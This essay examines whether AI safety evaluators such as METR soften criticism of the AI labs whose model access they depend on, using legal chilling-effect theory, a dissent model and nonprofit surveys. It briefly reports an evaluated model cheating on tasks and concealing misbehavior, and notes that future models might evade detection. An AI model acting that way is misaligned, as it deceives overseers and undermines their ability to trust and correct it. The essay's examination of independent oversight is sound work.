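# Self-censorship among AI safety organizations that depend on the goodwill of AI labs

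## What the claim says and why silence is hard to interpret

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, companies and research groups that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some test models for dangerous abilities, while others write policy proposals, collect data on the industry, train researchers or campaign in public. The systems that worry them most come from a few labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models.

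Some AI safety work is possible only if a lab cooperates. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access, and they cannot check a claim about internal safeguards without seeing some internal information. The claim is that this dependence leads organizations to soften or withhold public criticism of labs, although no lab has asked them to. If so, some of the people best placed to notice a problem at a lab also have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. A false accusation of self-censorship, however, discredits honest work, and the accused organization has almost no way to clear itself.

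### What one organization gets from labs

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is an evaluator, meaning an outside organization that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims.

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its income comes mostly from donations by individuals, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR also declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page, and this rule is stricter than its earlier one.

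METR does accept free use of labs' models. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a fundraising post that several labs gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything in particular. She gave this as one example of why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

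METR has also had access and information that customers cannot buy. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model before release, a "railfree" version of it, the raw text of the model's reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's practices. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

An organization with $71 million in new commitments could presumably pay for much of its own model usage, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* partly supports this. It lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of which METR labels as partnerships with the developer. The three labeled "No company involvement" all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download.

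### The kinds of tie

Access, in the wide sense, means anything a lab can grant or withdraw, such as unreleased models, free usage, non-public information and meetings with staff. A lab's goodwill is its willingness to keep granting access, funding, jobs or a hearing. A tie is any relationship that puts an organization at risk of losing something if a lab is displeased. A penalty is a loss that a displeased lab imposes on a critic, such as withdrawn access. The same situation arises outside AI wherever there is a gatekeeper, meaning a party that controls something others need for their work. A government ministry, for example, is a gatekeeper for the reporters it briefs.

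Evaluators depend on labs most for access to early models and internal information. METR's arrangement with labs has long been informal, so a lab can end it without breaking any promise. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement about its early pilot tests, says that companies had given METR non-public access and compute credits. It adds that METR thought formal access commitments were important but did not yet have them. In June 2026 METR still described its work with OpenAI as free of "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

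A wider range of researchers gets free usage than gets early access. University groups and independent researchers who never see an unreleased model may still use a lab's credits to run experiments.

Money comes either from the lab itself or from its staff, who may hold shares in it and donate some of the proceeds. Evaluators disagree about whether to take it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the opposite rule from METR's. Apollo, also an evaluator, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should come to resemble larger, established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. These rules remove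 the most direct incentive to find what the client hopes for in return for the fee, but Apollo, like any contractor, still has an incentive to be hired again. METR has no fee to lose, but a lab could still cut off the tokens and early models it provides, so it is not obvious which of the two evaluators is freer to speak.

Job prospects tie individual staff to the labs more than they tie organizations. Barnes explained that METR has to hire researchers who might otherwise work at a lab, and to compete with the pay there. A nonprofit that takes no industry money can still employ someone who would like to work at Anthropic in two years. This applies to think tanks and training programmes as much as to evaluators.

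Being heard by a lab's decision-makers is the least tangible tie. METR's *Featured Research* mentions that METR has advised developers on their frontier safety policies, the documents in which labs set out how they will manage severe risks. Policy institutes that want labs to adopt a proposal need someone at those labs to read it. A group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development needs much less goodwill from labs because they have little it wants, though its donors or volunteers may have friends at one.

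### Five reasons for the same omission

In a hypothetical case, a lab promises to spend six weeks testing each new model for dangerous abilities before release. An evaluator with early access learns that the lab tested its latest model for ten days. A month later, the evaluator publishes its report on that model without mentioning the shortened testing.

The evaluator may agree with the lab. Its staff may have concluded that ten days were enough, perhaps because the model was a small revision of one the lab had already tested at length. In that case, they have no criticism to withhold. Their agreement could still be biased, since people who talk to a lab's researchers every week may come to see things as those researchers do. That bias is arguably worse than fear because the people who have it don't notice it, but it isn't self-censorship, because they aren't withholding what they believe.

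Outsiders have great difficulty recognizing sincere agreement, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. METR reported that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and that the model had concealed misbehavior. It then called the discovery of all this "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment (a model pursuing dangerous aims of its own). It reasoned that such openly visible problems suggest OpenAI would also notice worse ones, and it praised the company for monitoring its internal use and sharing incidents. An informed person could believe all of this, but someone anxious to stay on good terms with OpenAI could also have written it. METR also warned that better-behaved future models might worry it more, since they could have learned to evade detection. That warning is some evidence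 of sincerity, because a writer who only wanted to please OpenAI would have had little reason to include it.

Another possibility is that the evaluator lacks the evidence or the remit. Perhaps the figure of ten days comes from a single remark by an employee over lunch, which a careful organization would not publish. Or perhaps the evaluator had agreed to measure what the model can do, not to check whether the lab kept its promises. Some organizations state such limits publicly. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything and that its top priority was the science of evaluations. *Support us*, by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, says that Epoch takes no position on AI policy and does no lobbying, so one can infer very little from its silence on whether a lab ought to have released a model. But organizations choose their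 own remits, and one that feared a quarrel could choose a remit that excludes the awkward questions. Its silence would then look consistent with its remit.

Silence can also be contractual, when a signed agreement forbids speaking. The evaluator learned about the ten days from the lab's confidential files, which it saw only after signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). METR did its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, under NDA and had no right to disclose its findings. Its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was also under NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR said that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and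 that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some of this silence comes from an organization's own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows staff to comment on labs only from public information. They may say that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that a lab has nothing close to some level of capability. New staff practise this in mock questioning. So a METR employee who gives a bland answer about a lab at a conference may be following this training, not worrying about how the lab might react.

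An organization can at least usually disclose that it has signed a confidentiality contract, as METR did, and readers can discount its reports accordingly. But these contracts cover less than people sometimes assume. METR was free to publish anything based only on public information. If the lab in the invented case had mentioned the ten days in its own launch announcement, an NDA like METR's would not explain why the evaluator's report left them out.

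Strategic restraint is choosing not to criticize in public because one thinks private persuasion will work better. Here the evaluator's director calls the lab's head of safety, says ten days is not enough, and gets a commitment to run the remaining tests. She thinks a public complaint would have made the lab defensive and achieved nothing. Whether she is right is a question of tactics that outsiders can't judge if they never learn of the call.

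Strategic restraint is the reason for silence that people most easily confuse with fear, sometimes in their own case. Suppose the director says, "If we publish this, they will cut us off, and then nobody will be testing their models." That sounds like strategy, and her motive may be entirely public-spirited, but the expected penalty is stopping her. One way to sort the cases is to imagine that the lab could not retaliate. If she would still prefer the phone call because people listen better in private, her silence is strategic restraint. If she would publish, the remaining explanation is self-censorship.

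Self-censorship is holding back a criticism that one believes and would otherwise make, for fear of a penalty. In this version of the story, the draft includes the paragraph about the ten days, and nobody at the lab has seen it or hinted at anything. The director thinks about the next model, due in spring, and about the tokens that the research team uses every day, and deletes the paragraph. Lawyers and social scientists call the loss of legitimate speech through fear of a penalty a chilling effect. The speech is lost even if the lab would have ignored the criticism or thanked her for it.

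Self-censorship is related to anticipatory compliance, which means doing what a powerful party is thought to want before it asks. Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026) credits the historian Timothy Snyder with the phrase "anticipatory obedience", for people and institutions that obey an autocrat before any direct threat. According to Protect Democracy, their fear usually comes from having watched the autocrat go after somebody else. A lab is not an autocrat, so the comparison is limited, but fear of a lab would also be easier to understand if labs had punished critics before.

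All five explanations lead to the same published report. They can overlap, since a director may half agree with the lab, slightly doubt her evidence and be somewhat afraid.

Open criticism doesn't settle the question either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research and development, and concluded that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. METR made this blunt judgment public even though Anthropic gives it tokens and access, so such ties don't always silence an evaluator. They could still make criticism gentler or limit it to topics where the lab has invited it, and METR lists this review as a partnership.

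### Two questions

One question is how to tell self-censorship from real agreement and other innocent reasons for silence. Another is whether the feared loss of access is realistic. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because organizations might fear labs that would never punish them, or speak freely because they underestimate a real danger.

The most direct way to find out whether people hold back is to ask them in a survey, but this relies on their knowing and admitting it. Insiders' testimony gives more detail about motives, but only from those who choose to come forward. Records of behaviour don't depend on candour, because they let researchers compare what dependent and independent people have said about the same thing. A difference still wouldn't prove fear, since people who like a company may be the ones who seek ties with it. Agreements and funding rules can show when a contract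 explains someone's silence.

Answering the second question requires cases in which someone criticized a gatekeeper and the consequences are known. Other fields may have fuller records of such cases because they have had gatekeepers for much longer than AI safety has. In AI, the confidentiality that protects labs' secrets can also hide these consequences. METR's policy is to classify information about its relationships with labs by sensitivity. It warns staff against even confirming that METR lacks access to something, because that also reveals information. An evaluator with rules like these could lose its access after a critical report without outsiders finding out.

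## Theory: why an organization goes quiet without being asked

The director who deleted the paragraph about the ten days had received no threat, and she did not know what the lab would have done if she had published it. Theorists of self-censorship disagree about how she decides without knowing this. Some assume that she estimates the danger and weighs it against the value of speaking. Others think that she mostly copies what people in her position do.

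### Fear under uncertainty

The first kind of theory comes from American free-speech law. *Understanding Chilling Effects*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2022), traces the term "chilling effect" to a 1951 law review article and says the Supreme Court made it prominent over the next two decades. A classic case is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), about an Alabama libel law that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would hold back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try.

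*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) turned this reasoning into a general account. A person wants to say something lawful, and she may even know that it is lawful. But courts make mistakes, so if she is rational she allows for the chance that a judge will wrongly rule against her, and for the cost of defending herself even if she wins. If the expected loss is larger than what she gains by speaking, she says nothing. This can happen without anyone threatening her, and even if legislators wrote the law with different speech in mind.

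A legal system can wrongly punish protected speech or wrongly allow harmful speech. Schauer considered the first error more harmful to society because speech has a "transcendent value," so he thought the law should lean toward allowing too much speech.

An evaluator also faces two possible errors, but it has reason to rank them the other way round. If its director publishes and the lab cuts her off, the loss is large and sudden, and she has to explain it to her board. If she stays silent when the lab would have done nothing, she probably never learns of the mistake, and the public bears most of the loss. A conscientious director can therefore lean toward silence to avoid what looks like the worse mistake, which is much the same reason Schauer wanted judges to lean toward speech.

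Schauer had the state in mind, although the punishments he listed include losing a government benefit, which is somewhat like losing access to a model. Youn (2013) left more room for private gatekeepers by defining a chilling effect as occurring whenever some possible consequence deters a person from acting. If anything, uncertainty should be greater with a lab than with a court, because courts publish their rules, give reasons and allow appeals, and a lab that grants access informally doesn't have to do any of this. Penney mentions the historian Quentin Skinner's work on seventeenth-century writers who thought that merely knowing they live under a power that can interfere at will makes people less free. METR's informal arrangements put it in roughly that position, however well the labs behave.

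An organization may withhold criticism because it fears being punished for something else. The legal economist Louis Kaplow showed in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that requiring less proof before punishing deters more harmful acts but also discourages more desirable ones. A lab has good reason to cut off an evaluator that leaks its secrets, but if it would do so on slight evidence, a careful evaluator will also avoid honest criticism that might look like a leak.

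### A worked decision

Let b be the benefit an organization sees in publishing a criticism, L the value of its access to the lab, and p the chance that publishing will end that access. The organization should publish if b is greater than p × L.

Suppose that b, the value of publishing a criticism, is 2 and L, the value of access to the lab, is 40. The organization breaks even if its chance of being cut off is 2 divided by 40, or 5%. An organization that puts the chance at 20% expects to lose 8 by speaking, four times what it would gain, so it stays silent. If the lab would really cut off a critic only 2% of the time, the true expected loss is 0.8, less than the gain of 2, and the organization should have published.

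An organization that wrongly expects a lab to punish criticism won't discover its mistake by staying silent, because the surest way to see how the lab reacts is to criticize it. The mistaken belief can last for years, whereas an organization that wrongly expects the lab to tolerate criticism finds out quickly when it speaks up.

Correcting the mistake by experiment would be slow. Suppose the estimate of 20% rests on five earlier criticisms by various organizations, one of which led to its author losing access. It would take fifteen more criticisms without a penalty to bring the rate down to 5%, the break-even point. The organization estimates that the expected loss from the first of these would exceed the benefit by 6, so it has no reason to start. It could learn from what happens to others, but confidentiality rules like METR's can keep such episodes hidden.

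An organization that makes the opposite mistake, believing the risk of losing access is 2% when it is 20%, speaks up and fairly soon loses its access. Over time, the organizations that still had access would include many that were too cautious and few that had been too bold, even if the lab had never tried to select for caution.

At an estimated 20%, the organization still publishes any criticism worth more than 8. Readers would see an occasional severe report and might conclude that the organization speaks freely, even though it withheld every criticism worth between 0 and 8. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report is therefore compatible with this kind of self-censorship at an evaluator, but is not evidence of it.

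### Obeying before anyone asks

The organization in the example worried about a penalty, but it could also reason directly about what the lab would like. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. A party that depends on another considers how the other would respond before it acts, and it changes or abandons any plan the other would dislike. The powerful party gives no order and may not learn that a plan existed. For example, when a government drops a bill because it expects parliament to vote it down, there is no record of a defeat.

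So someone could search a lab's correspondence and find no instructions to evaluators, and the lab could honestly say it had never asked for anything, even though evaluators had adjusted to it every week. But the search would also find no instructions if the lab had no influence. Friedrich's rule explains why a lack of instructions doesn't settle whether the lab had influence, but settling that requires other evidence.

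Protect Democracy credits the phrase "anticipatory obedience" to Timothy Snyder, but the word-history site Wordorigins, in *anticipatory obedience* (2024), found it in an 1898 commentary on the New Testament by Handley Moule. Moule used it approvingly for the conduct of a devoted son who meets a loving parent's wishes before hearing them. The phrase had entered political writing by 1975. In 1980 the political scientist Seweryn Bialer applied it to Stalin's officials, who started acts of terror on their own initiative because they thought their superiors would want them, a practice the superiors encouraged and called vigilance.

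Both older uses are relevant to AI safety. Moule's version doesn't require fear, so it could apply to people at evaluators who like and admire the people they know at labs. Bialer's officials show that a subordinate who guesses at a superior's wishes may do something nobody had decided to order. Similarly, an evaluator could suppress a criticism that the lab's own safety team would have welcomed.

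Snyder's version, in *On Tyranny*, adds that people who obey without being asked show a government how much it can get, which it might not have known. "A citizen who adapts in this way is teaching power what it can do," he writes.

Evaluators' silence can change a lab's conduct even if nobody at the lab set out to intimidate them. Suppose no evaluator mentions that they had ten days for testing instead of six weeks. The managers planning the next release notice that the short schedule caused no trouble, and they allow eight days.

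The phrase "anticipatory obedience" spread in October 2024, when the owner of the *Los Angeles Times* stopped his editorial staff from endorsing Kamala Harris for president and the owner of the *Washington Post* decided that his paper would endorse nobody. Both men had business interests that Donald Trump could damage if he won. The *anticipatory obedience* entry reports that the *Post* then lost a quarter of a million subscribers, about a tenth of its total. So silence can also bring a penalty, which an organization would have to weigh against the risk of speaking. But readers could see that an expected endorsement was missing, whereas an evaluator's donors can't object to the omission of a paragraph they never knew about.

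### Conforming to what others do

Penney proposes that chilling is mainly a form of social conformity, and he thinks fear of punishment is the wrong place to start in explaining it. He cites research in which the measured deterrent effects of legal sanctions are often "modest to negligible". People often don't know what the law is, and many don't weigh costs and benefits before they act.

On his account, self-censorship begins when people are unsure what they are allowed to do. They look at how others like them behave and what respected people say is proper, and they follow their lead, partly because others may know better and partly to avoid disapproval. As a result, they often say what fits the norm and only sometimes stay silent.

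In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to move, and people who judged alone gave varying answers. When they judged in groups of three and answered aloud, their estimates converged. They kept to the group's answer even when they later judged alone, which suggests that they had come to believe it.

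A new evaluator may be in a similar position when it writes its first report. Its staff wonder whether it is normal to mention that a lab shortened the tests. They read earlier reports, find no such remarks and leave theirs out, without thinking about tokens or future models. The earlier evaluators may have left theirs out because of an NDA. In this way, one organization's NDA could make silence customary among organizations that never signed one.

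Not all of this is self-censorship. Staff who come to think that such remarks are out of place aren't withholding anything. Others may hide their preferences in public, a behavior the economist Timur Kuran has studied, but they may fear their colleagues' disapproval rather than a penalty from a lab. A field could therefore become uncritical with little self-censorship, and the public would be no better off than if self-censorship were the cause.

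Penney's objections to deterrence probably apply less to organizations than to individuals. Much of his evidence concerns criminal law and people who barely know the rules. An evaluator's director has weeks to decide, perhaps a lawyer to consult, and only a handful of labs to consider, so she could plausibly make something like the calculation above. Conformity seems a more likely explanation for the small choices that never reach her, such as which question an analyst asks or whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable".

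Penney expects a stronger chilling effect when a threat is more personal. The effect would then be strong in AI evaluation, where there are few evaluators and the labs know them by name. But he also says people can conform to a norm of harsh speech. Someone in a group that campaigns against labs may find it harder to praise one than to attack it. If he is right, an organization's peers could influence what it says as much as its dependence on a lab does.

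### A simulation of dissent

In most of these accounts, the powerful party hardly changes. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which it adapts to what people do. The model has one authority, such as a government, company or social media platform, and many individuals. Each individual has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1, and a boldness, which measures how much acting on that desire matters to them compared with avoiding punishment. In every round, they choose how much dissent to express, never more than they desire.

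The authority sets its tolerance (the level of dissent it leaves alone), the severity of its punishments, and its level of surveillance, v. It notices dissent of level a with probability v + (1 − v) × a, which rises with both surveillance and the strength of the dissent.

People fall into three groups. Compliant people want no more dissent than the authority tolerates, so they say all they want to. Self-censoring people want to say more but hold back. Defiant people also want to say more, and they say it despite the risk. Which group someone falls into depends on how the authority punishes dissent. Daymude and colleagues call punishment uniform when every infraction gets the same penalty, and their example is a government that restricts press access for any reporter it considers antagonistic. Proportional punishment grows with the offence, like a speeding fine.

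Their formulas give surprisingly different results for the two. Take a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and people with a boldness of 2. Under uniform punishment with a severity of 1, people whose desired dissent lies between 0.2 and 0.6 retreat to 0.2. Above 0.6 they speak fully, because holding back would now cost them more than the expected punishment:

(2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (2 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6

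Under proportional punishment with a severity of 2, the pattern reverses. People who want to express dissent of up to 0.6 express all of it, because the authority is less likely to notice a small offence than a large one and punishes it more lightly. People with stronger views stop at 0.6.

If the model carries over to evaluators, the form of the penalty would affect which criticisms they withhold. A lab that ended access over any unwelcome report would hear the most serious complaints but few moderate ones. A lab that used graded penalties, such as slower replies or fewer free tokens, would hear plenty of mild complaints, and its harshest critics would tone theirs down.

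The formulas also work when individuals can only roughly estimate the authority's settings, because people act on what they believe. Someone who overestimates the severity holds back as much as they would if the estimate were correct, as in the 20% example.

Daymude and colleagues model an authority that wants to limit both dissent and the resources it uses to punish dissenters. They prove that for any population, some policy silences everyone. Under that policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest person. Since everyone then obeys, it never has to punish anyone. A lab that has never penalized a critic could therefore be either harmless or thoroughly feared.

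An authority rarely knows its population that well or can impose such a policy overnight, so the researchers also simulated one that starts out moderate and adjusts by trial and error. In each round it makes a small random change to one setting and keeps the change if its total costs don't rise. In one run with 100,000 individuals and an average boldness of 2, the authority first relaxed until it tolerated everything, around round 250. Then it tightened, and each time the limit moved, people with strong views dissented a little less to stay within it. The boldest held out for a while, which caused a burst of punishments around round 750, but by round 5,000 there was almost no dissent left.

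When average boldness was 8, the simulated authority failed to find a policy that suppressed dissent in the same number of rounds, and it kept tolerating nearly everything. In Arizona State University's *When speaking out feels risky*, Stephanie Forrest explained that speaking out early matters so much because "the cost of punishing an entire population simultaneously is too high". Once most people have gone quiet, an authority can easily punish the rest.

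The model fits Snyder's warning well, but it is a weak guide to AI safety. Its authority dislikes all dissent, whereas a lab may want some criticism from evaluators, because approval means little from an evaluator that never disapproves. There are only a few evaluators, compared with 100,000 individuals in the model, so each may think about how the others will react, and an evaluator that one lab drops can still work with another. The individuals in the model also can't talk to the authority in private, and they start afresh each round, whereas an evaluator that loses access may lose it for years. The researchers illustrate their results with cases such as Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign, which invited criticism before punishing the critics, but they did not fit the model to data.

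### Criticizing together

The simulated authority holds back when it would have to punish too many people at once, and acting as a group also changes the result of the decision example. Suppose five organizations would each gain 2 from criticizing a lab, have access worth 40, and believe the lab would retaliate 20% of the time. An organization acting alone expects to lose 8, so it says nothing. If all five publish a joint criticism and the lab would punish only one of them, picked at random, each faces a 4% chance of punishment. The expected loss falls to 1.6, which is less than 2, so all five should sign. They should sign even if a joint statement makes retaliation more likely, as long as the chance stays below 25%.

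This depends on the lab punishing only one of the five evaluators. If it would cut off all five, each again has an expected loss of 8. A lab that values outside testing would presumably hesitate to lose every evaluator at once. Protect Democracy has this protection in mind when it argues that institutions that defend each other give an attacker more to lose by going after any one of them.

The choice of victim matters too. Protect Democracy observes that autocrats often begin with organizations that have few resources. If the five expect the lab to pick the most dependent signatory, that one faces the full 20% and withdraws. The next most dependent then becomes the likely victim and withdraws as well, and so on until nobody is left. To prevent this, the stronger organizations would have to promise the weakest some protection in advance, such as money to replace its free tokens or a refusal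 to work with the lab if the lab cuts it off.

Even if the victim is chosen at random, each organization might prefer that the others sign. If four will sign anyway, a fifth signature may add only 0.5 to the effect, less than the signer's expected loss of 1.6. The organizations can solve this by agreeing to publish only if all five sign. Each signature is then worth the full 2 again, because the criticism won't appear without it.

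Confidentiality makes a joint statement harder. Evaluators with separate NDAs may not be allowed to tell one another what they have seen, so they would probably have to rely on public information.

### When silence is the right choice

By this calculation, an organization is sometimes right to keep quiet. If the chance of losing access really is 20% and the access is worth 40, speaking has an expected loss of 8, which outweighs a benefit of 2. The public might agree with the silence if the access lets the evaluator find dangers in future models that nobody else could find.

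Private persuasion can justify silence even when the lab could not retaliate. Suppose a phone call to the lab's head of safety has an even chance of getting the missing tests run, and that getting them run is worth 6. The call is then worth 3 on average, while publishing is worth 2. If publishing first would make the lab defensive and the call useless, the director should make the call.

That argument applies only until the call fails. Once the lab has said no, the director can still publish, and she again chooses between 2 and p × L. Persuasion no longer explains her silence, unless she thinks publishing would spoil the next call. This is a serious reason, since people do speak less openly to someone who has criticized them in public. But the lab can also punish her by refusing to hear her, so strategic restraint becomes very hard to tell apart from fear of a penalty.

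The case for silence rests on several assumptions that an organization can check at least in part. The estimate of p needs a firmer basis than a general feeling that labs are touchy. L should measure what the access does for the public and exclude the pleasure of being an insider. The director also needs a way to check whether the lab kept the promise it made by phone, because a lab gives up very little by making a private commitment that nobody can verify. And she has to believe that nobody else needs the information, but a regulator or a customer might have acted on the news about the ten days even if the lab did not.

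Private influence may depend on a willingness to go public, because a lab has less reason to listen to an evaluator it knows will never publish. Access also does the public little good if the evaluator learns of problems and reports none of them. In the example, access is worth twenty criticisms, so an organization that has withheld twenty to protect its access has given up as much as the access was worth. If the true risk of losing access was 2% per criticism, publishing all twenty would have carried about a one-in-three chance of losing it.

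## Surveys: how often people say they hold back

An organization that overestimates the danger of speaking won't discover its mistake by staying quiet. But researchers can sometimes find people who faced a threat that was never carried out and ask them what they did. The sociologist Joanna Kempner did this with American scientists whose work members of Congress had attacked.

### After a threat that came to nothing

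In July 2003, the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Four of them paid for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October, other Republicans asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a congressional staffer then mistakenly sent him a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Republicans apologized and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it anyway, defended them all and withdrew none.

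For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner sent a questionnaire in 2006 to all 162 researchers involved in the controversy, asking how it had changed their research practices. She received 82 replies (51%). About half of those who replied (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."

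About a quarter (24%) had changed the research itself. Most of these, 17% of all respondents, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. The other 7% had reframed their work. One of them stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Four of the 82 respondents changed careers, and one of these left academic research.

The scientists had reason to be afraid, since the amendment had nearly passed. No one lost a grant, yet half of the respondents changed how they described their work. About 10% felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called it a badge of honor and said it made them more determined to finish their studies. But Kempner found that these researchers censored themselves too, so people who sound defiant may still be holding back.

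The respondents were more worried about the field than about themselves. While 55% agreed that the political climate made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought the controversy had hurt their own chances. Kempner's explanation is that they felt fairly safe because they had already removed the words that might get them into trouble. For the same reason, an evaluator's director could honestly say that she isn't worried about losing access. Asking people what they have deleted is therefore likely to reveal more than asking whether they are afraid.

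The scientists said that NIH project officers, who advise applicants, often recommended removing the words. Most regarded this as cosmetic, though one said that some recommendations came close to proposing a different project. All scientists also adapt their proposals to what funders want, even when there is no controversy. Kempner counted only changes that people attributed to the controversy, but they were recalling decisions made over two or three years, and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. She does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

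### Fear and silence among American nonprofits

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 led to several larger surveys. His administration issued orders against diversity programmes, tried to freeze federal grants and threatened to investigate large foundations. In early February, the Communications Network, a professional association, surveyed 340 people who work in communications. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025), 56% worked at nonprofits, 27% at foundations and the rest in adjacent fields such as academia. Neither that article nor Brathwaite's *Mission, message* (2025) gives a response rate.

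When asked about their main communications challenges, 63% of respondents at nonprofits named fear of government retaliation or loss of funding for advocacy, compared with 29% at private foundations and 55% overall. Some of the people who reported this fear may have spoken out anyway.

The same survey suggests that fear and silence don't always go together. Brathwaite reports that 40% of nonprofits had issued a public statement about the new administration's actions, but only 20% of private foundations had, even though foundations were about half as likely to report fear. Foundations may have had less to protest about, since they generally don't receive government money. Sean Gibbons, the network's head, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some organizations might be waiting for strategic reasons, because responding to every announcement wastes a lot of effort.

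Some foundations were probably more afraid than the 29% suggests. In *Chaos, Cruelty, and Coercion*, Bolduc (2025) writes that foundation leaders told him they were "laying low" or that their lawyers had advised them to "stay under the radar". A communications officer at such a foundation might call the same policy prudence in a questionnaire.

The share of people who report fear also depends on the options they are given. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Challenging Times* (2025) describes another survey, which 585 of the 893 nonprofit leaders on a standing panel answered in February 2025. Of those who answered, 24% listed backlash or opposition to their organization's mission among their most pressing concerns, while 66% listed reduced or uncertain funding. Someone who expected to lose a federal grant for speaking out could reasonably have chosen either.

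A later survey by the same organization asked about actions. In August and September 2025, Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues (2026), in *A Sector in Crisis*, asked nonprofits what they had done to reduce the risks they faced, and 397 answered:

| Action taken | Share of nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Changed the language describing their work in public materials | 40% |
| Changed the language they used internally | 20% |
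| Moved programmes away from certain areas | 15% |
| Moved communications from writing to speech | 14% |
| Reduced public communications generally | 13% |
| Took none of the listed actions | 20% |

As with the NIH scientists, changing words was much more common than giving up topics. One nonprofit for girls and women sometimes wrote "youth" or "community" instead. If people at AI safety organizations behave similarly, they would soften the wording of reports more often than they would drop reports.

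Outsiders can find even less when organizations share their findings in speech instead of writing. Harrison-Byrne's *When trust is not enough* describes off-the-record conversations with American nonprofit staff. One organization was delaying a research report because its staff feared publication could attract scrutiny or harm the communities they worked with. They were looking for ways to share what they had learned without a formal written record.

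Some nonprofits changed their language because a funder wanted them to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nearly two-thirds of 408 nonprofit leaders in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's summer survey had experienced or expected pressure from funders to change how they talked about their work in public. The Center's *A Message for Philanthropy in the 2025 Giving Season* (2025) describes foundations that required grantees to change legal wording on their websites to avoid becoming a target. The 40% therefore includes an unknown number of nonprofits that were following a funder's instructions. A gatekeeper can also affect organizations it has never dealt with, if their funders are afraid of it.

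### Counting edits instead of asking

Researchers can avoid relying on people's candour by looking at what organizations publish instead of surveying opinion. *Hiding In Plain Sight* (2025) took this approach. It was published by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), a group that studies and criticizes American foundations. A script compared the home pages of 773 large foundations in March 2025 with archived versions from the previous year. The researchers then searched the differences for a dozen keywords about climate, diversity and gender, and checked each match by hand.

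A study of 773 foundations found relevant changes at one in twelve. One had replaced "Black and Brown" people with "all people", and another had renamed its "Equity and Diversity" section "Building Social Capital". The foundations that made such changes accounted for about a fifth of the money the whole group gave each year.

NCRP calls these foundations "self-censoring", but its evidence doesn't establish this. No one asked the foundations why they had made the changes. The researchers guessed that some feared investigation or the loss of donors, some wanted to protect their grantees, and some were relieved to have an excuse to drop commitments they had never wanted. The last group would not have been self-censoring, because the changes brought their home pages closer to their actual views. The researchers also thought that some changes might be coincidence, and they had no count from an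 ordinary year of how many home pages lose such words.

More than half of the foundations that made changes gave less than $25 million a year, which suggests anticipatory compliance. NCRP infers that their assets were below $500 million, the minimum the administration had set for its first round of investigations. They seem to have adjusted to a threat aimed at larger foundations, although they may have worried about later rounds or about their grantees.

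NCRP also searched the websites of the 230 funders that gave over $25 million a year and found that 73% had published no response to the political crisis. The search doesn't show whether the funders that had published nothing were afraid, indifferent or supportive of the administration.

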